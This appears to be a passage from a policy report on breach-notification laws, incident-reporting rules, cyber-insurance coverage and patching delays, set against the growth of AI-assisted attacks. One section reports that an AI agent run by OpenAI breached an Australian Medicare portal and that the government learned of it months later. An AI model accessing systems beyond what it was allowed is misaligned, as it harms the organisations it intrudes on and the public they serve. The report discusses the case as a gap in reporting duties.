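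*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* follows individual firms instead of states. Breaches fell more at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data, faced stricter privacy rules, or had more digital and other intangible assets. Both outside attacks and breaches that began inside the firm fell. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Ashraf and Sunder likewise found that firms invested more in security and appointed cybersecurity officers.

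Both studies could be right if the laws mainly affect large companies with a lot of customer data. Suppose a state has 100 reported breaches a year, 10 of them at such companies. If a law cuts those companies' breaches by 30% and doesn't affect anyone else's, the state's total falls by 3%, far too little for Vaaler and Greenwood to detect. Researchers who followed only the large companies would have a much better chance of detecting the 30% drop. Murciano-Goroff's finding that larger firms updated their software the most also fits this explanation.

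The fall is more convincing because notification laws bring more breaches into the open. Vaaler and Greenwood cite an earlier study by Nieuwesteeg in which notifications rose after the laws. A firm-level study that finds a fall despite this bias may well understate the improvement. But companies in states that acted early may have been strengthening their security for other reasons, and neither study can fully rule that out.

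The *MIS Quarterly* result is therefore moderately good evidence that some companies became harder to breach. It is much weaker evidence that this happened at small firms with few security staff, which cheaper attacks affect most.

### Europe's stricter version

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations of every kind to report breaches and lets regulators impose large fines without showing that anyone suffered a loss. US attorneys general have weaker powers, so the GDPR gives some indication of what breach notification can do when the regulator has strong ones.

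In *Regulating data*, a study of American companies, Motoki and Pinto (2025) report that breaches became less likely after the GDPR. They compared firms exposed to the regulation with those that were not. In the week the GDPR became enforceable, the exposed firms lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their market value relative to the others, partly because their sales grew more slowly afterwards. Investors evidently expected the regulation to be costly. By contrast, Ashraf and Sunder found that share prices rose around the passage of the American notification laws.

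Investors also seem to have punished breaches more severely. According to the University of East Anglia's summary of the study, a breach was associated with a fall of up to 5.3% in an exposed firm's share price over five days, compared with firms outside the regulation. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be up to $53 million, about nine times the dip in the 2006 American study. Motoki and Pinto think investors were anticipating fines and litigation costs. If so, a regulator's power to impose fines also makes investors more attentive to breaches.

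The share-price result rests on 62 breaches. If the finding that breaches became rarer depends on a similar number, it is weak. If 62 breaches were split evenly between exposed and unexposed firms, before and after the regulation, each group would have about 15, and a change from 15 to 11 could easily be chance. The GDPR also restricts what data firms may keep and requires them to protect it, so notification may have caused little of any improvement. Firms that do business in Europe tend to be large, so the study can't show how small organisations responded.

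### The size of the effect

Requiring firms to notify regulators may help the victims of a breach more than it improves firms' defences. Kesari links the requirement to a fall of almost a tenth in identity theft reports, while Vaaler and Greenwood found that it did not reduce breaches. Both results could hold if regulators mostly warn people and rarely frighten firms into improving their security. European evidence suggests that this could change if regulators could impose larger fines, but that evidence comes from a small number of breaches at large companies.

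If notification laws made intrusions a tenth less likely to succeed, the criminal's chance against a small firm in the earlier example would fall from 2% to 1.8%. An attempt at a $50,000 prize would then be worth $900 instead of $1,000, which is still three times the $300 it costs with AI. Every state has had a notification law since 2018, so today's breach figures already include any improvement these laws have brought.

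## What reporting incidents to governments and investors adds

A report to a government agency, unlike a consumer notice, can protect an attacker's next targets. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* gives this as the reason for sharing information quickly. Pooled reports could also show which controls fail most often, which would help firms and insurers decide what to pay for. Reports to investors are less useful for both purposes and, like consumer notices, work mainly by making a breach costly for the firm.

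### The main rules

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investor disclosure rule | An incident the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | The public | In force since December 2023 |
| US CIRCIA | A serious incident at a critical infrastructure operator | 72 hours | CISA, in confidence | Not in force; final rule sent for White House review |
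| EU NIS2 directive | A significant incident in a listed sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | National response team or regulator | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A product flaw under attack, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |
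| UK NIS Regulations | An incident with a significant impact on an essential service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | In force since 2018 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A wider range of incidents at more kinds of firm | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Sector regulator and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Still being amended in October |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, wrote the investor rule. Companies must file within four days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, not within four days of discovering the break-in. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the four-day filing requirement. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size, a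 general change not aimed at cyber incidents.

CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then a target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Poireault quotes an estimate from the security company Kiteworks that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final number could be lower, because many written comments asked for a narrower scope. CISA then held public meetings on the draft in June 2026, which the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*.

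In the EU, NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and many were late. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They report through a new online platform launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

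In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting firms meet several EU reporting duties through one portal. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they must still reach a deal with the European Parliament. The Parliament paused its own talks because of divisions in its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv.

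The British government introduced its Bill in November 2025 and has kept changing it. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government was considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen.

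### What British reports contain

Britain has had mandatory reporting since 2018, so its experience can show what such rules collect. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent 22 freedom of information requests to regulators and other public bodies, asking about incidents reported in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, funded the work.

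| Regulator's area | All reports | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England and Wales | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
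| Total | 103 | 30 |

The NCSC classed 89 incidents as significant or highly significant in its 2024 reporting year. Ali and Hicks infer that regulators may not hear about around two-thirds of such incidents.

That figure assumes that all 30 reported incidents are among the NCSC's 89, which is unlikely. One of the 30 was an infected plugin that put links to adult sites on a Scottish health board's website. Five were health boards' reports of the same breach at a supplier. None of Northern Ireland's eight was a direct attack on the organisation that reported it. Counting the supplier breach once and leaving out Northern Ireland leaves 18 incidents.

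The NCSC's count also includes attacks on government bodies and large companies that the regulations don't cover, as well as incidents it learns of from other sources, and its year ran from September 2023 to August 2024. So the gap between 30 and 89 doesn't measure how many organisations broke the rules, but it does show that a government relying only on reports made under the regulations would have a poor picture of serious attacks.

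Reporting thresholds are part of the problem because they differ between sectors. An English hospital must report an incident that puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. A digital service provider must report an outage if its users lose more than 750,000 hours of service in total. A provider with 300,000 users therefore need not report a two-hour outage (600,000 hours lost) but must report a three-hour one (900,000 hours lost). Regulators can have good reasons for setting different thresholds, but the differences make it hard to tell from the number of reports whether one sector is safer than another.

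Operators of essential services have to report an incident only if it has a significant impact on the service. If an intruder spends months inside an energy company's network without interrupting supply, the company has nothing to report. The zero reports from the energy sector could therefore mean that nobody attacked it, or that attackers got in and caused no outage. Reports of intrusions that haven't yet caused an outage would be more useful as warnings, because other companies would still have time to look for the same intruder. The British Bill would deal with this by covering events "capable of having" an adverse effect.

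Organisations sometimes report more than they must. The health department in England received 48 reports that fell below its threshold, and the water inspectorate for England and Wales received five, all about cyber incidents. But some reports arrive late. The Scottish Government received 11 of 20 reports more than 72 hours after the incident, though some of these may still have met the deadline, which runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The Scottish figures are also inconsistent, since health boards alone reportedly made 34 reports that year.

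Even if every incident were reported, regulators couldn't tell which controls had failed without recording how the attackers got in. All five cyber incidents that met the English health threshold were ransomware, but the department held no information on how any of them began. Other regulators refused to describe the attacks, some on national security grounds. Mascellino describes a new form that CISA is using to try to get more useful answers. People reporting an incident indicate whether it involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and the form uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. CISA has not said whether it will use this form for CIRCIA reports.

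### From a report to a warning

Reporting an incident protects others only if the agency passes on what it learns. Ali and Hicks found that CISA and its allies published 17 detailed advisories in 2024, of which 14 described real attacks. Britain's NCSC alone handled 430 incidents in its 2024 reporting year. These figures can't show what share of reports led to an alert, because they come from different countries and one advisory can draw on hundreds of incidents. But most victims' reports clearly don't produce a public advisory of their own.

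Four of the five ransomware advisories described a named group and when it had started attacking, so they give an idea of how quickly warnings come.

| Group | First attacks | Advisory | Delay | Known victims by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RansomHub | February 2024 | August 2024 | 6 months | At least 210 |
| Akira | March 2023 | April 2024 | 13 months | Over 250 |
| Black Basta | April 2022 | May 2024 | 25 months | Over 500 |
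| Phobos | May 2019 | February 2024 | 57 months | Not given |

Defenders went without help for less time than these delays suggest, because security companies had written about all four groups earlier. The advisories were also useful to later targets, since the groups were still active. But they summarised how established criminals work and came far too late to warn the early victims.

Governments have faster ways to warn defenders. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and it can add a flaw without writing a full advisory. Agencies also warn likely victims privately, but most of Australia's individual warnings drew on secret intelligence.

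People must also act on the warning. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. The listed flaws also tend to be better known and more dangerous, so the list can't explain the whole difference. Even 174 days is a long time to leave a flaw open when criminals are already using it.

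Suppose attackers break into ten firms a day through the same flaw and intend to hit 300 in total. The first victim notices on day 3 and reports it 72 hours later, and the agency publishes a warning two days after that, on day 8. By then 80 firms have lost data. If half of the remaining 220 fix the flaw at once, the warning saves 110 firms. Cutting the reporting deadline to 24 hours would save another ten.

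Now suppose AI lets the attackers hit 60 firms a day. They finish on day 5, and the warning saves nobody under either deadline. To save anyone, the first victim would have to notice sooner and the agency would have to publish almost immediately. The example understates the value of warnings, because real campaigns rarely stop so neatly and a warning also helps victims find intruders already inside. Still, shorter legal deadlines do little on their own, because detection and the agency's work take up most of the time.

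CISA's capacity to process these reports therefore matters. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was about to recruit for those posts while it finished the CIRCIA rule. In the rule's 2024 draft, CISA estimated that organisations would send it about 210,000 reports over roughly a decade, or more than 50 a day. Software could sort many of them, but a person would still have to decide whether three similar reports are a new campaign.

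### When someone else knows first

Reporting rules usually require the victim to report an incident, but the victim may be the last to know about it. In June 2026 an agent run by the AI company OpenAI breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. The trade magazine Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

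Three months is about 30 times as long as a 72-hour deadline. But a deadline for victims would not have helped if the Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion, because the 72 hours would never have started. In that case, the duty to report would have had to fall on the company whose agent carried out the intrusion. None of the rules in the first table was written for that situation, although the investor rule could apply to a listed AI company if the incident mattered enough to its shareholders. Britain's October amendment might lead to such a duty, but the government has left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

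The Medicare breach is an unusual case, and most attackers will not confess under any rule. The case is more relevant to AI companies and to suppliers of cloud services and software, who often see a break-in before their customers do. The Cyber Resilience Act already puts the reporting duty on manufacturers, who may learn of an attack on their product from one customer or researcher and can then warn its users in every country.

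### What investors learn

Before the SEC's rule, companies seem to have hidden their worst attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the firm disclosed it and 3.6% if the firm withheld it. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was a 40% chance that one had happened.

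For a company worth $1 billion, those falls are $7 million and $36 million. If an attack would cost the company $7 million when disclosed and $36 million when exposed, a manager who cared only about the share price would hide it whenever the chance of exposure was below 19%. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four companies for misleading statements about cyber incidents. Adding the largest penalty, $4 million, to the $36 million lowers the threshold only to 17.5%. The 3.6% fall may partly reflect more serious attacks, not just investors' anger at the secrecy, in which case the true threshold is higher.

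Ransomware groups may do more than the SEC to expose attacks, because they now publish victims' names to press them to pay. In November 2023 one group, ALPHV, complained to the SEC that its victim MeridianLink had not disclosed an attack, although the new disclosure rule had not yet taken effect. The rule gives victims a reason to disclose, but it also lets extortionists threaten to report those who don't.

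Enforcement has weakened since. The SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds in November 2025. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that SEC actions against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 fiscal year. Few of those actions would have concerned cyber incidents, but a company deciding whether an attack is material will know that the SEC is less likely to challenge its decision.

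The filings offer other defenders little because a company need not say which control failed. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. In the rule's first months, companies also used the new filing for incidents they hadn't yet judged material. In May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked them to report those under a different heading, because investors could not tell which incidents were serious. Changes in the number of filings during 2024 therefore reflect this relabelling as well as changes in attacks.

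Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it. They can improve the description without improving their security. But Ashraf and Sunder found that state notification laws led some large firms to appoint security officers, and the SEC's rule could have a similar effect. Credible studies of whether firms changed their defences after 2023 are hard to find.

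Smaller listed companies did not have to file incident reports under the rule until June 2024, six months after the others, so researchers could test its effect by comparing how the two groups' security changed. Breaches would be a poor measure because there would be too few of them in six months. If 2,000 smaller companies each had a 3% yearly chance of a serious breach, they would expect 30 in that time, and chance alone would often move the number by five or six. A rule that prevented a fifth of breaches would reduce the number by only six, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. External scans of how quickly companies patched their software would give a clearer answer, provided that the larger companies had not already improved their security before their own deadline.

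### What reporting costs

A firm in the middle of an attack may have to describe it to several agencies. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Patrick Miller of the consultancy AMPYX CYBER notes in *CIRCIA Harmonization* that one incident at a utility can lead to several reports, each with its own deadline and definition. About 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors, the largest category that CIRCIA would cover, already report to the Pentagon. Federal contractors that handle sensitive government data will face another 72-hour reporting duty, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*.

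The US government says it will reduce some of the overlap between incident reporting rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones. CIRCIA also set up a council to reconcile federal requirements, but nobody can say how much overlap will remain until the final rule appears.

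CISA's draft put the total cost to industry and government at $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per expected report. The average claim at the insurer Coalition was $116,000 in 2025. If a prevented breach saves that much, about one in nine reports would have to prevent a breach somewhere else to cover the total cost. Infrastructure operators usually lose more than Coalition's mostly small clients, so a lower rate might be enough. But neither the advisories nor the British figures are evidence that reports have prevented breaches that often so far.

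Legal caution makes incident reports less useful. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about what happens after a breach. They found that lawyers often run the investigation to keep its findings out of court, and may tell investigators not to write down what went wrong or what to fix. When they do, the firm has no written account of the cause to include in a report to the government.

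CIRCIA would reduce this fear by exempting reports from freedom of information requests and barring their use as evidence in enforcement cases. It would not protect the facts of the incident itself or answers that CISA obtained by subpoena. Another US law protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, but that protection is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to the newsletter CyberEyeQ. Infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew it for ten years and say that AI makes this urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If it lapses, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have more reason to object.

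Early reports can also help attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to give its first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, often before a fix exists. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the reporting platform sends each notification to the response teams of every member state where the product is sold. For a popular program, that could be all 27. A leak from any of them would show criminals where to look, and this matters more now that AI can build exploits quickly. The national team that first receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, but defenders elsewhere then go without a warning about a flaw that at least one attacker is already using.

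## How many organisations each lever reaches, and how long it takes

An insurer's demand or a disclosure law can work well for the organisations it covers but change little overall if it reaches few organisations or takes years to do so. The gaps matter most if the organisations left out have the weakest defences.

### Who has cyber insurance

Estimates of how many firms have cyber insurance differ several-fold, partly because they count different things. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), draws on interviews with 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025. Half of them were asked about insurance. Of these, 47% had some cyber cover, but only 10% had a separate cyber policy. The others with cover had it as part of a wider business policy.

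The research company GlobalData surveyed British firms in 2025 and found fewer small ones with cover, according to Life Insurance International.

| Size of business (staff) | Any cyber cover, DSIT | Separate cyber policy, DSIT | Any cyber cover, GlobalData |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10) | 45% | 8% | 26% |
| Small (10–49) | 55% | 15% | 40% |
| Medium (50–249) | 61% | 24% | 63% |
| Large (250 or more) | 54% | 32% | Not surveyed |

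All of these figures are rough. DSIT asked only 76 large businesses about insurance. It interviewed the person most responsible for security at each business, yet 22% didn't know whether they had cover. The share of small businesses with cover was 49% in 2024, 62% in *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) and 55% in the newest edition, but so many firms probably didn't buy cover and then drop it.

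Separate cyber policies are a better measure of pressure on security than add-ons to other policies, because insurers earn too little from add-ons to check anyone's defences. Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* reports American regulators' figures for 2024, when add-ons were 55% of the 4.4 million cyber policies in force but brought in only 4% of the $7.1 billion in premiums. That works out at about $120 a year for each add-on, compared with about $2,500 for a primary cyber policy.

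Most figures for other countries are lower than Britain's. Howden's *Rebooting growth* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 senior IT managers in which 29% of businesses in Germany, France and Spain had cyber insurance, and 22% in Italy. Howden, an insurance broker, found 39% in Britain the year before. In Canada, a survey with only 308 respondents found that 22% of small and medium-sized firms had cover and 12% had a stand-alone policy, according to HCAMag's *Fewer than half of Canadian SMEs feel vulnerable to cyber attacks*.

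The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* that take-up of cyber insurance is 5–10% among the smallest firms by revenue, 10–20% in the next group, 40–50% among mid-sized companies and 60–70% among large ones. An earlier set of these estimates divided the groups at revenues of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, according to Pain and Romanosky. The range for the smallest firms includes the 8% of British micro businesses with a separate cyber policy, so Swiss Re may be leaving out most cyber cover added to other policies.

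There is no reliable figure for how many American firms have cyber insurance, because regulators count policies rather than firms. Estimates of the number of policies also differ. AM Best counted about 4.7 million, according to Risk & Insurance, but *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) quotes the rating agency Fitch as saying that policies in force rose by about 34% in 2025, which would take the regulators' count to almost 5.9 million.

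Cheaper cover would probably attract only some of the firms without it. DSIT asked 267 uninsured businesses why they had no cover. The most common reason was lack of awareness (39%), followed by other budget priorities (34%), and 19% said cover was too expensive. In Howden's four countries, 45% saw no need for cover.

Take-up can still rise quickly. *Light Upon Cyber Insurance* (2026), by the French association of corporate risk managers, AMRAE, pools the client lists of 12 brokers and one insurer in France. The lists included 14,124 insured companies in 2024 and 20,996 in 2025, and the number with a turnover of €10 million to €50 million almost doubled. Some of the added companies may have switched from other insurers, so the rise in take-up was probably smaller.

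AMRAE credits part of this growth to online platforms with simplified underwriting. The average micro-enterprise in its data paid €645 a year. Insurers can reach such firms cheaply only by asking them fewer questions, so they can cover more firms while putting less pressure on each one. The new providers that won most of the mid-sized clients also offer technical support, which may partly make up for the weaker pressure.

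### Who has to disclose

Breach notification laws reach almost every organisation that holds personal data, whatever its size, but awareness of them is lower. In DSIT's survey, only 32% of businesses had guidance on when to report an incident externally.

Incident reporting rules leave out most businesses by design. Britain's planned ransomware duty, for example, would not cover small private firms. DSIT estimates that 612,000 British businesses, or 43%, had a breach or attack in the past year, which implies about 1.4 million businesses in all. Medium and large firms can't be much more than a tenth of the total, because only 25% of all businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses, 57% of medium ones and 76% of large ones.

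If they were a tenth of businesses, they would be about a sixth of those that had a breach or attack, because larger firms are attacked more often. At least five in six affected businesses would then be too small for the ransomware duty. Most of these faced nothing worse than phishing emails, which the government would not want reported anyway. Counting firms also understates the importance of larger ones, since a single attack on Jaguar Land Rover hurt many of its suppliers. But if only larger firms report, the government will learn little about how criminals break into small ones.

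### Where defences are weakest

Basic controls are becoming more common in Britain, but from a low level. The share of businesses that require two-factor authentication, the usual form of multi-factor authentication, rose from 40% to 47% in a year. The share with a policy of applying security updates within 14 days rose from 32% to 34%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

DSIT found that 90% of large businesses and 43% of micro businesses used two-factor authentication. In the past year, 84% of large businesses had trained staff in security, compared with 14% of micro businesses. Multi-factor authentication is more common still at companies that employ a security chief, at 94% in a survey of 397 French security chiefs that AMRAE quotes.

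Insurance and most reporting rules therefore reach larger businesses more than smaller ones, and the larger ones already have the controls. If insurers required two-factor authentication, that could lead at most one in ten large British businesses to adopt it. It could lead more than half of micro businesses to do so, but only 8% of micro businesses have a separate cyber insurance policy.

Small firms' defences may be weaker than they report. In the previous DSIT survey, 3% of businesses said they held a Cyber Essentials certificate, which would be about 43,000 businesses. At about the same time, the scheme had just over 31,000 certified organisations, including charities. Rounding and chance could explain part of the gap, but some managers probably wrongly believed they had a certificate, and they could be just as wrong about their patching.

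Howden Re, Howden's reinsurance arm, says insured companies fix software flaws faster than uninsured ones, but its summary gives no figures. Insurers may have caused the difference, or more careful firms may have been more likely to buy cover and be accepted.

### How long firms take to patch

Patching got slower in the year before the AI models of 2026 appeared. Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security. Across 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited had been fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier.

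Organisations had not fully fixed three-quarters of the flaws on the list, so the 43-day median probably covers only the flaws they did fix. If so, they fully fixed 13% of listed flaws within 43 days.

Some of Verizon's patching data came from Qualys, which sells tools that find unpatched software. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says Qualys contributed more than a billion records over four years. Qualys benefits if firms worry about slow patching. But organisations that pay for such tools are probably better at patching than most, so trailing-edge organisations may well take longer than 43 days. Bitsight's 2024 median for the flaws on CISA's list was also much longer, at 174 days.

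Organisations seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before while facing many more. *Security Stagflation*, by the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. If this is what happened, the problem is limited capacity rather than growing carelessness, and an insurer can't solve it by setting a shorter deadline.

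### The delays side by side

The table compares these delays with the pace of AI attack uplift. AISI estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and the last column shows how many doublings fit into each delay.

| Step | Time | Number of 4.7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns a security fix into a working exploit | Hours | Almost none |
| Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones | 6–7 months | 1.3–1.5 |
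| Organisations patch a flaw (Verizon median) | 43 days | 0.3 |
| Organisations patch a flaw on CISA's list (Bitsight median) | 174 days | 1.2 |
| A new insurance requirement reaches every client at renewal | 12 months | 2.6 |
| CIRCIA goes from statute to working rule | 57 months so far | 12 |
| All US states adopt a notification law (2003–2018) | 15 years | 38 |

The doublings measure the length of task AI can handle, not the number of attacks. The trend is unlikely to last for 38 doublings, but the column is useful for the shorter delays. An insurer that writes a requirement for today's attackers will still be introducing it to some clients when AI can handle tasks about six times as long.

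The delays also add up. The steepest price rises of the last hard market came about a year after ransomware surged, and clients still need time to install a control after their insurer demands it.

CIRCIA may be unusually slow, but the British government was still amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill 11 months after introducing it.

### What reach and adoption add up to

Suppose insurers or a law reach 40% of firms, half of those adopt a control because of it, and the control halves their risk. The average chance that an attempt succeeds then falls by 10% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1). If attempts rise by 30%, incidents still rise by 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17).

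The number of incidents changes by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 − r × a × e), where g is the growth in attempts, r is the share of firms the lever reaches, a is the share of those firms that adopt the control because of the lever, and e is the proportion by which the control cuts their risk. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Change in incidents |
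|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reached (r) | 40% | 10% to 47% | +27% to +15% |
| Reached firms that adopt (a) | 50% | 15% to 53% | +26% to +16% |
| Cut in risk (e) | 50% | 9% to 66% | +28% to +13% |
| Growth in attempts (g) | 30% | 0% to 80% | −10% to +62% |

The low estimate for reach is the share of British businesses with a separate cyber policy, and the high estimate is the share with any cyber cover. The range for the cut in risk comes from Marsh's comparisons of claims, and runs from 9% for stronger multi-factor authentication to 66% for central control of administrator rights. In Howden's survey, firms that used regular patching, strong passwords and email filtering reported over a third fewer attacks than firms that didn't, which is between Marsh's two figures. Careful firms are more likely to have all of these controls, so the true effects are probably nearer the bottom of the range.

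Adoption is the hardest input to measure. Two-factor authentication spread to another 7% of British businesses in a year. If insurers had caused the whole rise, and all of it had been among the 47% of businesses with cover, then 15% of covered businesses would have adopted it because of them. The upper figure, 53%, is the share of all businesses without two-factor authentication. Insurers could convert at most that share of their clients if those clients were typical.

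The evidence on attempted attacks is indirect, because researchers mostly count attacks that succeeded. The lower end of the range reflects Coalition's steady claims frequency from 2022 to 2025. Recorded ransomware attacks worldwide rose more than 30% in 2025, to 7,419, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates*. Howden Re counted more than 5,000 organisations on the websites where criminals name their victims in 2025, and more than 4,500 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 80% higher than in 2025. Criminals mainly name victims who refuse to pay, and more victims now refuse, so the true growth in attacks is probably smaller.

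The share of British businesses reporting a ransomware attack, however, fell from 3% to 1% in DSIT's latest survey, though the survey ended before the models of April 2026 appeared. All of these sources count successful attacks, so wherever defences improved, attempts must have grown faster than the recorded figures. For example, if recorded attacks rose 30% while the average chance of success fell 10%, attempts rose 44%.

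Varying the growth in attempts across its range changes the result by 72 percentage points, while no other input changes it by more than 15. Even with reach, adoption and the cut in risk all at the top of their ranges, the average chance of success would fall by only 16%, and a 20% rise in attempts would cancel that gain. The calculation assumes that AI increases the number of attempts but not their chance of success. If AI made each attempt 11% more likely to succeed, that alone would cancel the 10% reduction in the starting case.

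Organisations adopt a control only once, but attempts may keep growing. If attempts grow 30% a year, a control that cuts their average chance of success by 10% offsets about five months of growth. The cut also takes effect gradually. If the requirement starts in January and clients renew evenly through the year, on average only half of them are subject to it during the first year, so the cut that year is 5%. To hold incidents steady while attempts grow 30% a year, insurers and governments would have to cut the average chance of success by 23% every year.

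The 40% figure for reach is probably too high, because reach depends on the share of break-ins that happen at insured firms. In the Dutch ransomware data, a fifth of victims had insurance. Howden matched only 9% of the ransomware victims named in the first half of 2025 to insured companies in its own database, which may be incomplete. With reach of 10% to 20%, the average chance of an attack succeeding would fall by 2.5% to 5%. Reach may be higher for email fraud, which affects small firms with broader policies, but those policies come with few security requirements.

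A law that puts little pressure on each firm can make up for it by reaching more firms. If a notification law reached every firm and led one in twenty to adopt a control that halved an attack's chance of success, the average chance of success would fall by 2.5%. An insurance market that reached a tenth of firms and persuaded half of them to adopt the same control would have the same effect. American states already have notification laws, so any such gain there has already happened.

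### If attackers move to firms without cover

The calculation assumes that attackers don't react to better defences. They may turn to firms that nobody has pressed to improve, and the average would not show this shift in who is harmed.

Suppose 1,000 firms each face 10 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, so that there are 200 break-ins. Insurers reach 400 of the firms, and half of those halve their risk. Break-ins at covered firms fall from 80 to 60, those at the other 600 stay at 120, and the total falls by 10%. Now suppose attackers also move a quarter of their attempts from covered firms to the rest:

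| | Before | After, no shift | After, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 80 | 60 | 45 |
| Other firms | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| All firms | 200 | 180 | 185 |

Total break-ins still fall by 7.5%, but uninsured firms suffer 17% more. Insurers would see a 44% fall among their own clients and could easily conclude that their requirements work nearly twice as well as they do.

Some claims data fit a shift towards weaker firms. In Europe and Britain, Chubb received 0.85 claims per 100 policies from smaller clients in 2024 and 1.58 in 2025. Over the same period, the rate fell from 1.98 to 1.51 among mid-sized clients and from 2.31 to 1.75 among large ones. The figures suggest a move towards smaller firms, but they can't show a move towards uninsured ones because all of these firms had insurance. The rate for smaller clients was also 1.58 in 2020, so the rise may be a return to normal.

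French claims are harder to interpret. AMRAE's figures imply that claims from companies with a turnover of €50 million to €1 billion rose from 8.7 to 12.4 per 100 insured, while the rate for companies just below that size stayed at about 7. AMRAE attributes part of the rise to lower retentions, which let companies claim for smaller losses. More small claims should have lowered the average claim, but it rose from about €68,000 to €116,000. Mid-sized French companies therefore seem to have suffered worse attacks, although a few very large losses could also have raised the average.

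The share of insured firms among ransomware victims should have fallen if criminals were avoiding them, but it did not. It was 8% in Howden's data for 2024 and 9% in the first half of 2025, and Howden Re later put it at roughly 10% in the worst-affected sectors for 2025. However, more firms bought cover in that time, and insured victims who refuse to pay are more likely to appear on the criminals' websites, so a small shift away from insured firms could go unnoticed.

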